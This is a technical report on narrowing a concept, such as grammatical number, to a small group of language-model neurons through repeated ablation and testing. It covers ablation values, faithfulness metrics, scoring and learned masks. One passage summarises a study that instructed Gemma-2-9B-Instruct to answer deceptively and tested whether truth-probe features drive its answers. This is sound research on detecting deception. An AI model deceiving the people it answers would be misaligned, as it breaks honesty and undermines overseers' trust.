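# Narrowing a concept to a small group of neurons by repeated pruning and testing

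## What does it mean for a group of neurons to carry a concept?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. What it learns is stored in billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts, and no engineer chooses which of them distinguish a singular subject from a plural one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have to find this out by experiment. In one common method, they pick a concept, meaning a property of the input or of the model's behaviour that they can label in examples, such as "the subject is plural". They switch off some of the network's neurons, test what changes in the output, discard the neurons that seem not to matter, and repeat until a small group remains.

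This report calls the loop of pruning and testing "narrowing" and the neurons that survive it the "core group", which need not be unique or complete. Narrowing is not the name of a single published algorithm. It could also be called distilling a concept down to a few neurons, but this is unrelated to the better-known distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large one. Related work uses terms such as circuit discovery, neuron selection and minimal neuron sets, and does not always prune neurons. For instance, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prunes the connections between components, starting at the output and working backwards.

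Switching a neuron off is called ablation, a term borrowed from biology, where it means removing or destroying tissue. In lesion studies, neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the abilities lost when it is damaged. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term into AI in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Lesions can be much cleaner in artificial networks than in brains because a researcher can remove exactly one neuron, run the same input again, and put the neuron back.

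### Neurons and the residual stream

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons, work on one token at a time. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

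An MLP neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its input weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. If $x$ is the stream, $k_i$ the input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ its output vector and $g$ the nonlinear function, the layer as a whole computes

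$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x\cdot k_i).$$

A toy model with a two-number stream shows how one activation can change a prediction. The prompt is "The parents", and the vocabulary contains only "are" and "is". The first number in the stream is the logit of "are", and the second is the logit of "is". Before the neuron acts, the stream is (1, 2), which gives "are" a probability of 27%. The neuron's input weights are (1, 0.5), so its input is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Because this is positive, the activation is also 2. The neuron multiplies its output vector, (0.5, −0.5), by the activation and adds the result, (1, −1), to the stream. The stream becomes (2, 1), and the probability of "are" rises to 73%. Setting the activation to zero returns the probability to 27%.

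*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) derives the general rule behind this arithmetic, which is that a neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of each token $w$ by $\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$, where $e_w$ is the token's own vector. The rule covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers also process what the neuron adds, so the full effect of removing it can be larger or smaller than the direct effect.

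Researchers use the word "neuron" loosely. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can refer to a single dimension of any activation in the network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve it for the value that comes out of the nonlinearity. There is a good reason for this narrower definition: the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden units would generally change the model's behaviour. The residual stream can be rotated without changing the behaviour, as long as every matrix that touches it undoes the rotation, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that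 make verbs agree with subjects. The groups they found using hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those they found using the coordinates of the MLP's output. The model has 14,336 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, or roughly 459,000 in total.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether people can interpret what neurons add to the stream. They sampled ten output vectors per layer from GPT-2 and from a second model trained on Wikipedia text, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 tokens that each vector promotes most. The students could tie 37% of those tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 55% in the Wikipedia model, compared with 16% and 23%, respectively, for random vectors. This suggests that a fair number of neurons promote tokens related to a recognisable concept, such as units of measurement or drinks. It doesn't show whether the model depends on this effect.

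### Correlating, decoding and using

People can mean different things when they say that a group of neurons carries the plural, and each claim needs different evidence. They may mean that the neurons' activity correlates with plural subjects, that a trained classifier can read the plural off their activations, or that the model uses them when it picks a verb.

Correlation is the easiest to establish, by running many sentences labelled singular or plural through the model and finding which neurons are more active on the plural ones. The classifier, or probe, is a small separate model that learns to predict the label from the group's activations. It can succeed even where single neurons correlate only weakly with the label. Suppose neuron A's activation is a large number that varies at random from sentence to sentence, plus 1 if the subject is plural, and neuron B's is the same random number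 without the addition. Neither neuron is much use alone, but A minus B is always 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one.

Even a perfect probe does not show whether the model uses the information. Suppose the toy model has a second neuron, which also has an activation of 2 on every plural subject but whose output vector is (0.5, 0.5). It raises both logits by 1, so the softmax probabilities do not change. A probe can read the concept from this neuron without error, but the model's prediction does not depend on it. In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) named this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by the rest of the network. This is why *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises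 treating probes as a source of hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by intervention, that is, by changing the activations and watching the output.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show how large the gap can be between what reveals a concept in a model's activations and what affects its answers. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a probe that detects truth in its activations. They then broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They ranked these features by how heavily the probe weights them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, though this was well above chance. Ablating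 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

That comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also shrinks, to 12% against 8.5%, when they build the rankings on one half of the data and test on the other. The more informative result is that the features the probe ranked highest had little effect on the model, even though they shifted the probe's reading about five times as far as the shared features did.

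### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or the neuron's average activation. The choice of value affects the results. Researchers test whether a group of neurons is necessary for a behaviour by ablating the group and checking whether the behaviour is lost. They test whether the group is sufficient by ablating the other neurons under study and checking whether the behaviour survives.

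*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests both necessity and sufficiency for a set of neurons that matter for arithmetic whether the problem is written in symbols, code or words. A "knockout" run ablates only these neurons, and performance degrades rapidly, while ablating an equally large random set has little effect. A "keep-only" run ablates the other neurons in the late MLP layers and preserves nearly all of the arithmetic performance. This shows sufficiency only within those layers, because attention and the earlier layers stayed intact. Sufficiency is always relative to the neurons a researcher chose to ablate, and the group may still depend on everything outside that range.

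Neither property implies the other, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose that neurons A and B each add 1 to the logit of "are" when the subject is plural, and that the rest of the network gives "is" a higher logit than "are". The table shows which verb ends up with the higher logit.

| Neurons left active | "is" starts 0.5 ahead | "is" starts 1.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | are | are |
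| A alone | are | is |
| B alone | are | is |
| Neither | is | is |

With a head start of 0.5, neuron A is sufficient but not necessary, because either A or B alone is enough to get the verb right. With a head start of 1.5, A is necessary but not sufficient, because getting the verb right takes both neurons. The pair is necessary and sufficient in both cases. A and B themselves are the same in both columns, so whether a neuron is necessary depends on its relation to the other neurons, and may change on prompts with a different head start.

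Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point with logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An OR gate corresponds to the smaller head start and an AND gate to the larger one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also warns that activations can be sufficient for a behaviour but unnecessary because of redundancy.

However, "sufficient" can refer to different tests. Heimersheim and Nanda run the model on a corrupted prompt, copy in a component's activation from a clean run, and check whether the behaviour returns. Their made-up example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Copying in that neuron's clean activation is enough to restore "Prize", because the activation already reflects the head's work. The same neuron would fail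 a keep-only test that ablated the head, since "Nobel" would never reach it. For narrowing, the keep-only test is stricter, because the surviving neurons have to compute their activations from whatever the ablation leaves.

### Dedicated neurons, copies and patterns

The test results depend on how the network represents the concept. The simplest case is a few dedicated neurons, each with its own role. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes something close to this in pythia-1b, a small open model. There, 18 neurons and one attention head carry the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) to the point where the model predicts the verb. This circuit is nearly as necessary and sufficient as the full set of components studied, with about 1/6000 as many MLP neurons. The paper does not present it as the complete mechanism, since a second attention head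 and some neurons active at prepositions also carry agreement information.

A network may also carry a concept redundantly, so that losing one neuron changes little. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Ablating all six neurons shifted the model's predictions by a median of 4.99, a drastic change, while ablating any one of them did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The toy network reproduces it with six neurons and a head start of 3.5, where any four of the neurons still carry the verb but three do not. The neurons'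 contributions overlap and add up to more than is needed, but no single neuron could do the job alone.

A concept may also be a pattern over many neurons, each contributing a small part, which is called distributed encoding. The pair of neurons whose difference indicated the plural was a small example; real cases can involve far more neurons and need some mathematics to describe. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explaining the image classifier AlexNet one neuron at a time misses much of what it represents, and that directions across many neurons give explanations that are more complete and easier for people to interpret. In language models, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) finds that related concepts reuse particular combinations of neurons, so the groups for two concepts can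 overlap.

Ablating neurons one at a time does not distinguish a concept stored in several copies from one distributed across a pattern of neurons, because every neuron looks unimportant in both cases. The sufficiency test does distinguish them, since a small group of neurons will be enough on its own if there are copies, but not if the concept needs the whole pattern.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, for example legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Ablating it disturbs how the network processes all of them, so a change in the output may be unrelated to the concept under study. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Each feature then spreads over several neurons that also help represent other features.

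*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) gives superposition as a reason to distrust explanations of single neurons. Shilov and colleagues cite a different explanation for much apparent polysemanticity, proposed by Nick Cammarata in 2026, in which a neuron generalises step by step across related patterns until the first and last no longer look related. Even where superposition occurs, it does not rule out small groups. Arora and colleagues start from the premise that concepts need not line up with neurons, and still find that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement in Llama.

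## How do repeated rounds of ablation and testing work?

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which makes $2^{458{,}752}$ possible groups, far too many to test them all for the smallest one that carries the plural. Narrowing instead follows a single path through these groups, pruning one batch of neurons at a time.

### The loop

Published methods differ in the details and often skip some of the steps. A full version for subject-verb agreement would run like this:

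1. Collect examples with the concept ("The parents near the car"), matched examples without it ("The parent near the car"), and unrelated text as a control. Set some of each aside for the end.
2. Choose an output measure, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the wrong one.
3. Score every neuron by how much the measure depends on it.
4. Ablate the lowest-scoring batch.
5. Run the examples again and see how the measure has changed.
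6. If the measure is still above a fixed threshold, discard the batch. Otherwise restore it and try a smaller one.
7. Score the survivors again, with the discarded neurons still ablated.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until the loop cannot remove even the single lowest-scoring neuron.
9. Check the core group on the examples set aside in step 1.

In pseudocode, with `F` for faithfulness (the share of the behaviour that a group preserves):

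```
kept = all neurons in scope
fraction = 0.5
repeat:
    ablate everything outside kept, then score each neuron in kept
    batch = lowest-scoring fraction of kept (at least one neuron)
    trial = kept without batch
    if F(trial) >= 0.9 on the search examples:
        kept = trial
    else if batch has more than one neuron:
        fraction = fraction / 2
    else:
        stop
on the held-out examples:
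    report F(kept) and F(all neurons in scope except kept)
    ablate kept and report the damage to the control text
```

The threshold of 0.9 is arbitrary, and a lower one gives a smaller group. The stopping rule does not prove that the group is minimal, since removing a different neuron, or several at once, might still be possible.

The matched examples separate the plural from the other factors in choosing a verb. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammatical number of the subject. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama that belongs to a group for subject-verb agreement and fires before forms of the word "be" in several languages. Zeroing a neuron like this could disrupt the model's predictions of both "is" and "are", so narrowing might keep it even if it held no information about number. A researcher can check whether it does by comparing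 its activation on the two sentences in a matched pair. The control text helps identify neurons that the model needs for almost any sentence.

The loop tests many groups of neurons and some will pass by luck, so the groups it keeps need to be checked on held-out examples. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, note that earlier studies evaluated their methods on the same examples they had used for the search. For their own largest set of prompts, they searched with 200 examples, tuned with another 200, and tested on 36,084 more.

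### Measuring what the model loses

The most common output measure is the logit difference. For a plural subject, it is

$$\mathrm{LD}=\log P(\text{are})-\log P(\text{is})=z_{\text{are}}-z_{\text{is}},$$

where $z$ is a token's logit. The two forms are equal because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum. For a singular subject, the two verbs swap places. In the toy model from the previous section, the logit difference is 1 with the neuron active and −1 with the neuron at zero.

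The logit difference ignores every other word in the vocabulary. If an ablation lowered the logits of "are" and "is" by 10 each, the difference would not change, but the model might no longer predict a verb at all. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. If $p$ is the full model's distribution over the next token and $q$ is the ablated model's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

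Zeroing the toy neuron gives a KL divergence of 0.46. For comparison, the divergence is 0.69 if a model is certain of one answer before the ablation and splits its probability evenly between that answer and another afterward. Under this measure, the surviving group has to preserve everything the model predicts at that point, including whether a verb comes next and in which tense. A search that uses KL divergence will therefore tend to keep neurons unrelated to grammatical number.

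Raw values are hard to compare across models, so researchers normalise them. Let $N$ be all the neurons in scope, $C$ the core group, and $L(C)$ the average logit difference when only $C$ is active and the rest of $N$ is ablated. $L(\varnothing)$ is the value with all of $N$ ablated. Then

$$F(C)=\frac{L(C)-L(\varnothing)}{L(N)-L(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}(C)=F(N\setminus C).$$

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the group preserves by itself. Completeness is usually defined as the share that remains without the group, so, confusingly, a lower score means a more complete group. A perfect group scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

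In the earlier example, neurons A and B each add 1 to the logit of "are", and "is" starts 0.5 ahead. The logit difference is 1.5 with both neurons, 0.5 with A alone, and −0.5 with neither. The faithfulness of A is therefore (0.5 + 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and its completeness is also 0.5, because B preserves the other half. If the researcher measures accuracy instead, the model gets the verb right every time with either neuron alone. A then scores 1 on faithfulness, which is perfect, and 1 on completeness, which is the worst possible, so a researcher who reported only faithfulness would miss neuron B.

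Faithfulness can also rise above 1. In pythia-1b, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found "pro-agreement" neurons that promote the correct verb and "anti-agreement" neurons that seem to push against it. Suppose the toy network has a third neuron that lowers the logit of "are" by 1. The full network's logit difference falls to 0.5, but A and B together still reach 1.5, so their faithfulness is 2. A loop that always removes the least helpful neurons would remove the third neuron first and appear to improve the model. Under KL divergence, the same change would count as damage. Scoring neurons by the absolute size of their effect would also protect the third neuron.

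All these scores depend on which part of the network is included. *Sparse Feature Circuits* measures faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* leaves out the first MLP layer at the subject's position, because ablating it damages the model's processing in general.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices that define an ablation test: how finely to divide the model, what kind of component to ablate, what to replace it with, at which token positions, whether the intervention destroys the signal or restores it, and whether it targets the group or everything outside it. Earlier studies combined these choices in many different ways, so a faithfulness of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in two papers. Token position also matters when the components are neurons. Arora and colleagues list the neurons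 in their groups by the token at which they fire, such as the subject, the preposition after it, or the noun just before the verb. Ablating a neuron at all positions is a broader intervention than ablating it only at the subject.

### Scoring the neurons

The most direct way to score a neuron is to ablate it and measure the change. An attribution score estimates that change without running the ablation. If $m_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\tilde m_i$ the value that would replace it, the estimate is

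$$s_i=(m_i-\tilde m_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}.$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial m_i$ is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation changes. When the replacement value is zero, the score is the activation times the gradient. The score is fast to compute because one forward run and one backward run of the model give the gradients of all the neurons at once.

In the toy model, the gradient of the logit difference is 1 and the activation is 2, so the score is 2, which exactly matches the drop caused by ablation. If the researcher measures the probability of "are" instead, the gradient is about 0.20 and the score is 0.39, but ablation lowers the probability by 0.46.

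The error can be much larger. If the activation were 10, the probability of "are" would be 99.99%, and a small change in the activation would barely move it. The score would predict a drop of 0.1 percentage points, but zeroing the neuron would cause a drop of 73. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object to gradient scores because a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current activation, and a highly nonlinear model may behave quite differently further away. Using the logit difference instead of the probability avoids the flattening caused by the final softmax, but not the nonlinear steps in the layers between the neuron and the output.

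A common repair, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the replacement value and the real activation. With $K$ points $m_i^{(1)},\dots,m_i^{(K)}$, the score becomes

$$s_i=(m_i-\tilde m_i)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\bigg|_{m_i^{(k)}}.$$

With five evenly spaced points, the estimated drop in the case above is 75 percentage points, close to the true 73. Each point requires one forward and one backward run. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a relevance score passed back through the network. In tests on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, the neuron groups chosen by relevance were more faithful on held-out sentences than those chosen by integrated gradients. A better score can therefore improve the group without extra rounds of pruning.

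### What replaces the activation

The value that replaces a neuron's activation during ablation can determine which neurons survive pruning. Imagine a "plural" neuron with an activation of 2 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones, and a "constant" neuron with an activation of 5 on every sentence. One unit of activation has the same effect on the verb in both neurons, and the data contain equal numbers of singular and plural sentences. The table shows how much each kind of ablation changes the two activations on a plural sentence.

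| Replacement value | Plural neuron | Constant neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −5 |
| Mean over the data | −1 | 0 |
| Resampled, from a random sentence | −2 or 0, equally often | 0 |
| Counterfactual, from the matched singular sentence | −2 | 0 |
| Peak, the most common value | −2 or 0, depending on how the tie is broken | 0 |
| Optimal, the constant that does the least damage | about −1 | 0 |

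With zero ablation, the constant neuron seems more important than the plural neuron, so the loop discards the plural neuron first. The constant neuron carries no information about the sentence, but later layers adapted during training to an input that always includes it. With mean, resampled, counterfactual or optimal ablation, the loop keeps the plural neuron. With peak ablation, the result depends on the data, because a few extra plural sentences would make 2 the plural neuron's most common value. This would hide the neuron's effect on plural sentences but not on singular ones.

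Li and Janson call the two kinds of harm "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the sentence as a different one or receives a combination of signals it never met in training. Only deletion tells a researcher what the neuron was contributing. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant

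$$a^*=\arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x,a),\,M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's output on input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A randomly chosen replacement only averages over the damage done by different constants, and the best constant is at least as good as the average.

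They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small using a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The components they ablated were attention heads and whole MLP layers, which are much larger units than neurons. The table's middle column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each other method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

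| Replacement value | Damage from optimal ablation, relative to this method | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, so only the size of the gap in the middle column is informative. The last column matters more for narrowing, because the loop discards neurons in order of rank. An agreement of 0.590 means that zero ablation and counterfactual ablation would discard quite different components. Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable standard for comparison, since it changes only what differs between two nearly identical prompts. But because the replacement comes from a prompt that resembles the original, it may leak useful information about the original. Counterfactual ablation also requires matched prompts, which are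 easy to write for the plural but hard to write for a concept such as sarcasm.

The choice of value also changes how good a small group appears. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task. With optimal ablation of everything else, the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling. A researcher using resampling would therefore need a larger group to pass the same threshold.

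Optimal ablation is hard to use inside the loop because the best constant for one neuron depends on which others are ablated, so in principle the researcher has to refit the constants for every trial group. Li and Janson consider this intractable for searches that test candidates one by one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, computes one constant per component in advance, starting from the mean and adjusting it for up to 1,000 training steps, and reuses these constants throughout the search. Each constant is the best value for ablating that component alone, but it may not be the best once thousands of others are ablated. Any constant taken from the task data can also let the ablated neurons keep helping with the most common answer. If most of the sentences are plural, for example, the fitted constant will favour "are".

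Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose peak ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to its most common value. They assume that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant, and that the most common value is a good estimate of this default. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in four models and measured how often each model's top prediction was right. The table gives this accuracy for two of them: Mistral 7B, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words.

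| Replacement value | Mistral, 50% ablated | Mistral, 90% ablated | RoBERTa, 50% ablated | RoBERTa, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 60.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 11.7% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.8% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Resampled (best of three versions) | 27.0% | 7.4% | 24.8% | 7.6% |

Peak ablation does the least damage in Mistral, but more than zero or mean ablation in RoBERTa once 90% of the neurons are ablated. In an image model, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were not statistically significant. Resampling performs badly partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Resampling from similar sentences would probably do less damage.

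It is unclear how far these results apply to narrowing in MLP layers. The neurons in this experiment are coordinates inside attention heads, and most are centred on zero, so their zero, mean and peak values are nearly the same. Pochinkov and colleagues avoided MLP neurons because their nonlinearity favours positive activations, which complicates the analysis. The mean for such neurons will usually be above zero, so the choice between zero and the mean could matter more. The experiment also chose neurons at random, so it shows how much each replacement harms the model, but not whether the choice of replacement changes which neurons a search keeps.

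Researchers often use the same ablation to find a group and to evaluate it, which biases the test in the group's favor. Repeating the final test with a different replacement value is a simple precaution. If the group passes with mean ablation but fails with counterfactual ablation, its faithfulness score depends partly on the choice of value.

### What the search costs

The amount of computation depends on how many neurons the loop removes per round and how it scores them. Testing Llama's neurons one at a time takes 458,752 evaluations per pass, and each evaluation runs the model on every example. With 100 example sentences, that is 45.9 million runs, which would take more than five days at an assumed 100 runs per second.

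Removing neurons in batches keeps the number of rounds small. Halving 458,752 neurons each round leaves 7 after 16 rounds, since 458,752 = 7 × 2¹⁶. Removing 20% per round takes about 50 rounds. The table compares the work needed to reach about 7 neurons if every cut succeeds at the first attempt. The third column is for a loop that scores neurons by ablating each remaining neuron individually in every round, and the fourth is for one that scores them by activation times gradient.

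| Schedule | Rounds | Single-neuron tests | Gradient scorings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank once and cut | 1 | 458,752 | 1 |
| Remove half per round | 16 | 917,490 | 16 |
| Remove 20% per round | about 50 | about 2.3 million | about 50 |
| Remove one neuron per round | 458,745 | about 105 billion | 458,745 |

Halving takes only twice as many single-neuron tests as ranking once, because half of them happen in the first round. With gradient scores, even the 50-round schedule takes only 50 forward and backward runs per sentence, plus 50 runs to test the cuts. Failed cuts add more runs, since the loop has to restore the neurons and try again with a smaller batch.

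It makes sense to use scores that take little compute while there are many neurons, and exact tests once there are few. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* had only 21 candidate neurons left near the end of its search. Testing them one at a time takes 21 evaluations. They can form about 2.1 million different groups, so one could test every group on a small model.

Another way to save time is to test fewer examples. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) average the model's last-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful sentences to get a single "concept vector", which they feed into GPT-2 Large as if it were an input token. They then zero each neuron in turn and add up how much the log-probabilities change for a list of hate-related words. The neurons with the largest totals are the "concept neurons". This takes one test per neuron instead of the 2,000 needed to test on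 every sentence.

The saving has drawbacks, since an average can blur differences between sentences and a last-layer vector is not the kind of input the first layer normally receives. The formula in *NEAT* also sends each layer's output straight to the final step that computes the logits, so it captures only a neuron's direct effect on them.

### Ranking once, re-scoring and learned masks

*NEAT* ranks the neurons once and keeps those at the top. The reason to score them repeatedly is that a neuron's importance depends on which other neurons are active. In the earlier example of neurons A and B with a head start of 0.5, ablating either one alone doesn't change accuracy, so both score zero. A single ranking would put both at the bottom and cut them, and the model would get the verb wrong. If A were removed and the remaining neurons scored again, B would now be essential and would be kept.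 Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, gives similar reasons for pruning in rounds. Doing so avoids a large cut based only on scores from the original network, and it measures redundancy relative to the neurons that are still there.

Evidence that re-scoring makes a practical difference is thin. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, with the task of completing "Mary gave the apple to". They pruned connections between components, not neurons, and compared three approaches:

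- ACDC, the search from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ablates connections one after another, with the earlier removals still in place, and discards any connection whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold.
- Edge Attribution Patching, or EAP, scores all connections at once with a gradient estimate and keeps the highest.
- Edge Pruning, their own method, learns which connections to keep by gradient descent.

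Each method removed about 96.6% of the connections. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better, and the running time on one GPU.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

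ACDC is much more faithful than EAP here, but that could be because it tests connections in sequence or because it uses real ablations where EAP uses estimates. The advantage is also inconsistent, since EAP performed better than ACDC when very few connections remained on a task where the model has to complete a date range with a later year. To isolate the effect of re-scoring, a researcher would have to keep the score, replacement value and final size the same and change only the number of rounds. With gradient scores, such a test on Llama would take very little compute.

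Edge Pruning works differently from both. Applied to neurons, a learned mask gives each neuron a number $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and blends its real activation with the replacement:

$$m_i'=z_i\,m_i+(1-z_i)\,\tilde m_i.$$

Each neuron's mask value $z_i$ ranges from 0 (fully ablated) to 1 (fully active). The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the mask values to keep the output close to the full model's. A penalty pushes as many mask values as possible towards zero. At the end, the researcher rounds each value to 0 or 1.

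Rounding the mask values could do a lot of damage if many of them were near 0.5. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore draw the values at random during training from a distribution that is stretched slightly past 0 and 1 and then clipped, so that many are exactly 0 or 1. They also gradually raise the target share of connections to remove. It was still hard to reach very small circuits with masks on the connections alone, so they added a second set of masks that could switch off whole components.

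A mask has an advantage over the greedy loop because it adjusts all the neurons together and can bring one back. If removing B later makes A necessary, the value for A can rise again, whereas the loop in the pseudocode never retests a neuron it has discarded. Li and Janson developed a different way of training masks and also improved on ACDC. Their circuit for the same names task had 385 connections, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss.

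Masks can also handle enough units for neuron-level work. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 GPUs to apply Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B. Their analysis covered 3.9 million connections, more than eight times the number of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. On a task with true-or-false expressions, a circuit of 1,464 connections reached 87.25% accuracy, compared with 89.25% for the full model. They also tested the method on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known, and it recovered both exactly.

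Still, learning the mask does not guarantee a better result. Bhaskar and colleagues left earlier pruning methods, which masked whole components, out of their comparison because those methods had performed much worse than ACDC in the paper that introduced it. The successful masks described here apply to connections, so their advantage may not carry over to neurons.

### Pruning with retraining

The loop resembles an older method from model compression, where engineers prune networks to save memory and time. The best-known version is iterative magnitude pruning, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin used in their 2018 work on the "lottery ticket hypothesis." They trained a network, removed the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again, repeating this for several rounds. They wanted to know whether a large network contains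 a small one that could have learned the task just as well if trained alone from the start.

Narrowing also alternates between cutting and testing, but it leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so it answers a different question. Suppose a researcher removes a neuron that carries the plural and then retrains the network. Another neuron may learn to carry it, as a later section describes, and the model will then pass the test again. This result shows that the remaining neurons can carry the plural, but not that they did so in the original model. If the weights are frozen instead, each remaining neuron responds to its inputs as it did before, though the inputs themselves may change.

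The experiment in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is an example of how retraining complicates the interpretation of pruning results. The researchers used small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. In each round, they randomly deleted one neuron from each pair with very similar activity, then trained the rest further. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed cleaner and more symmetrical patterns. One possible explanation, which motivated the experiment, is that the original network already contained these patterns but redundant neurons obscured them.

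This is difficult to establish because the retraining between rounds could have created the patterns itself. Do and colleagues also measured what share of the remaining weights they could disturb without making the picture unrecognisable. For the skull, it ranged from 5% to 63% depending on how they trained the network, so training clearly contributed to the outcome. That isn't a problem for their goal of obtaining networks with a cleaner structure, but it would be a serious objection to a claim about where the original network represented a skull.

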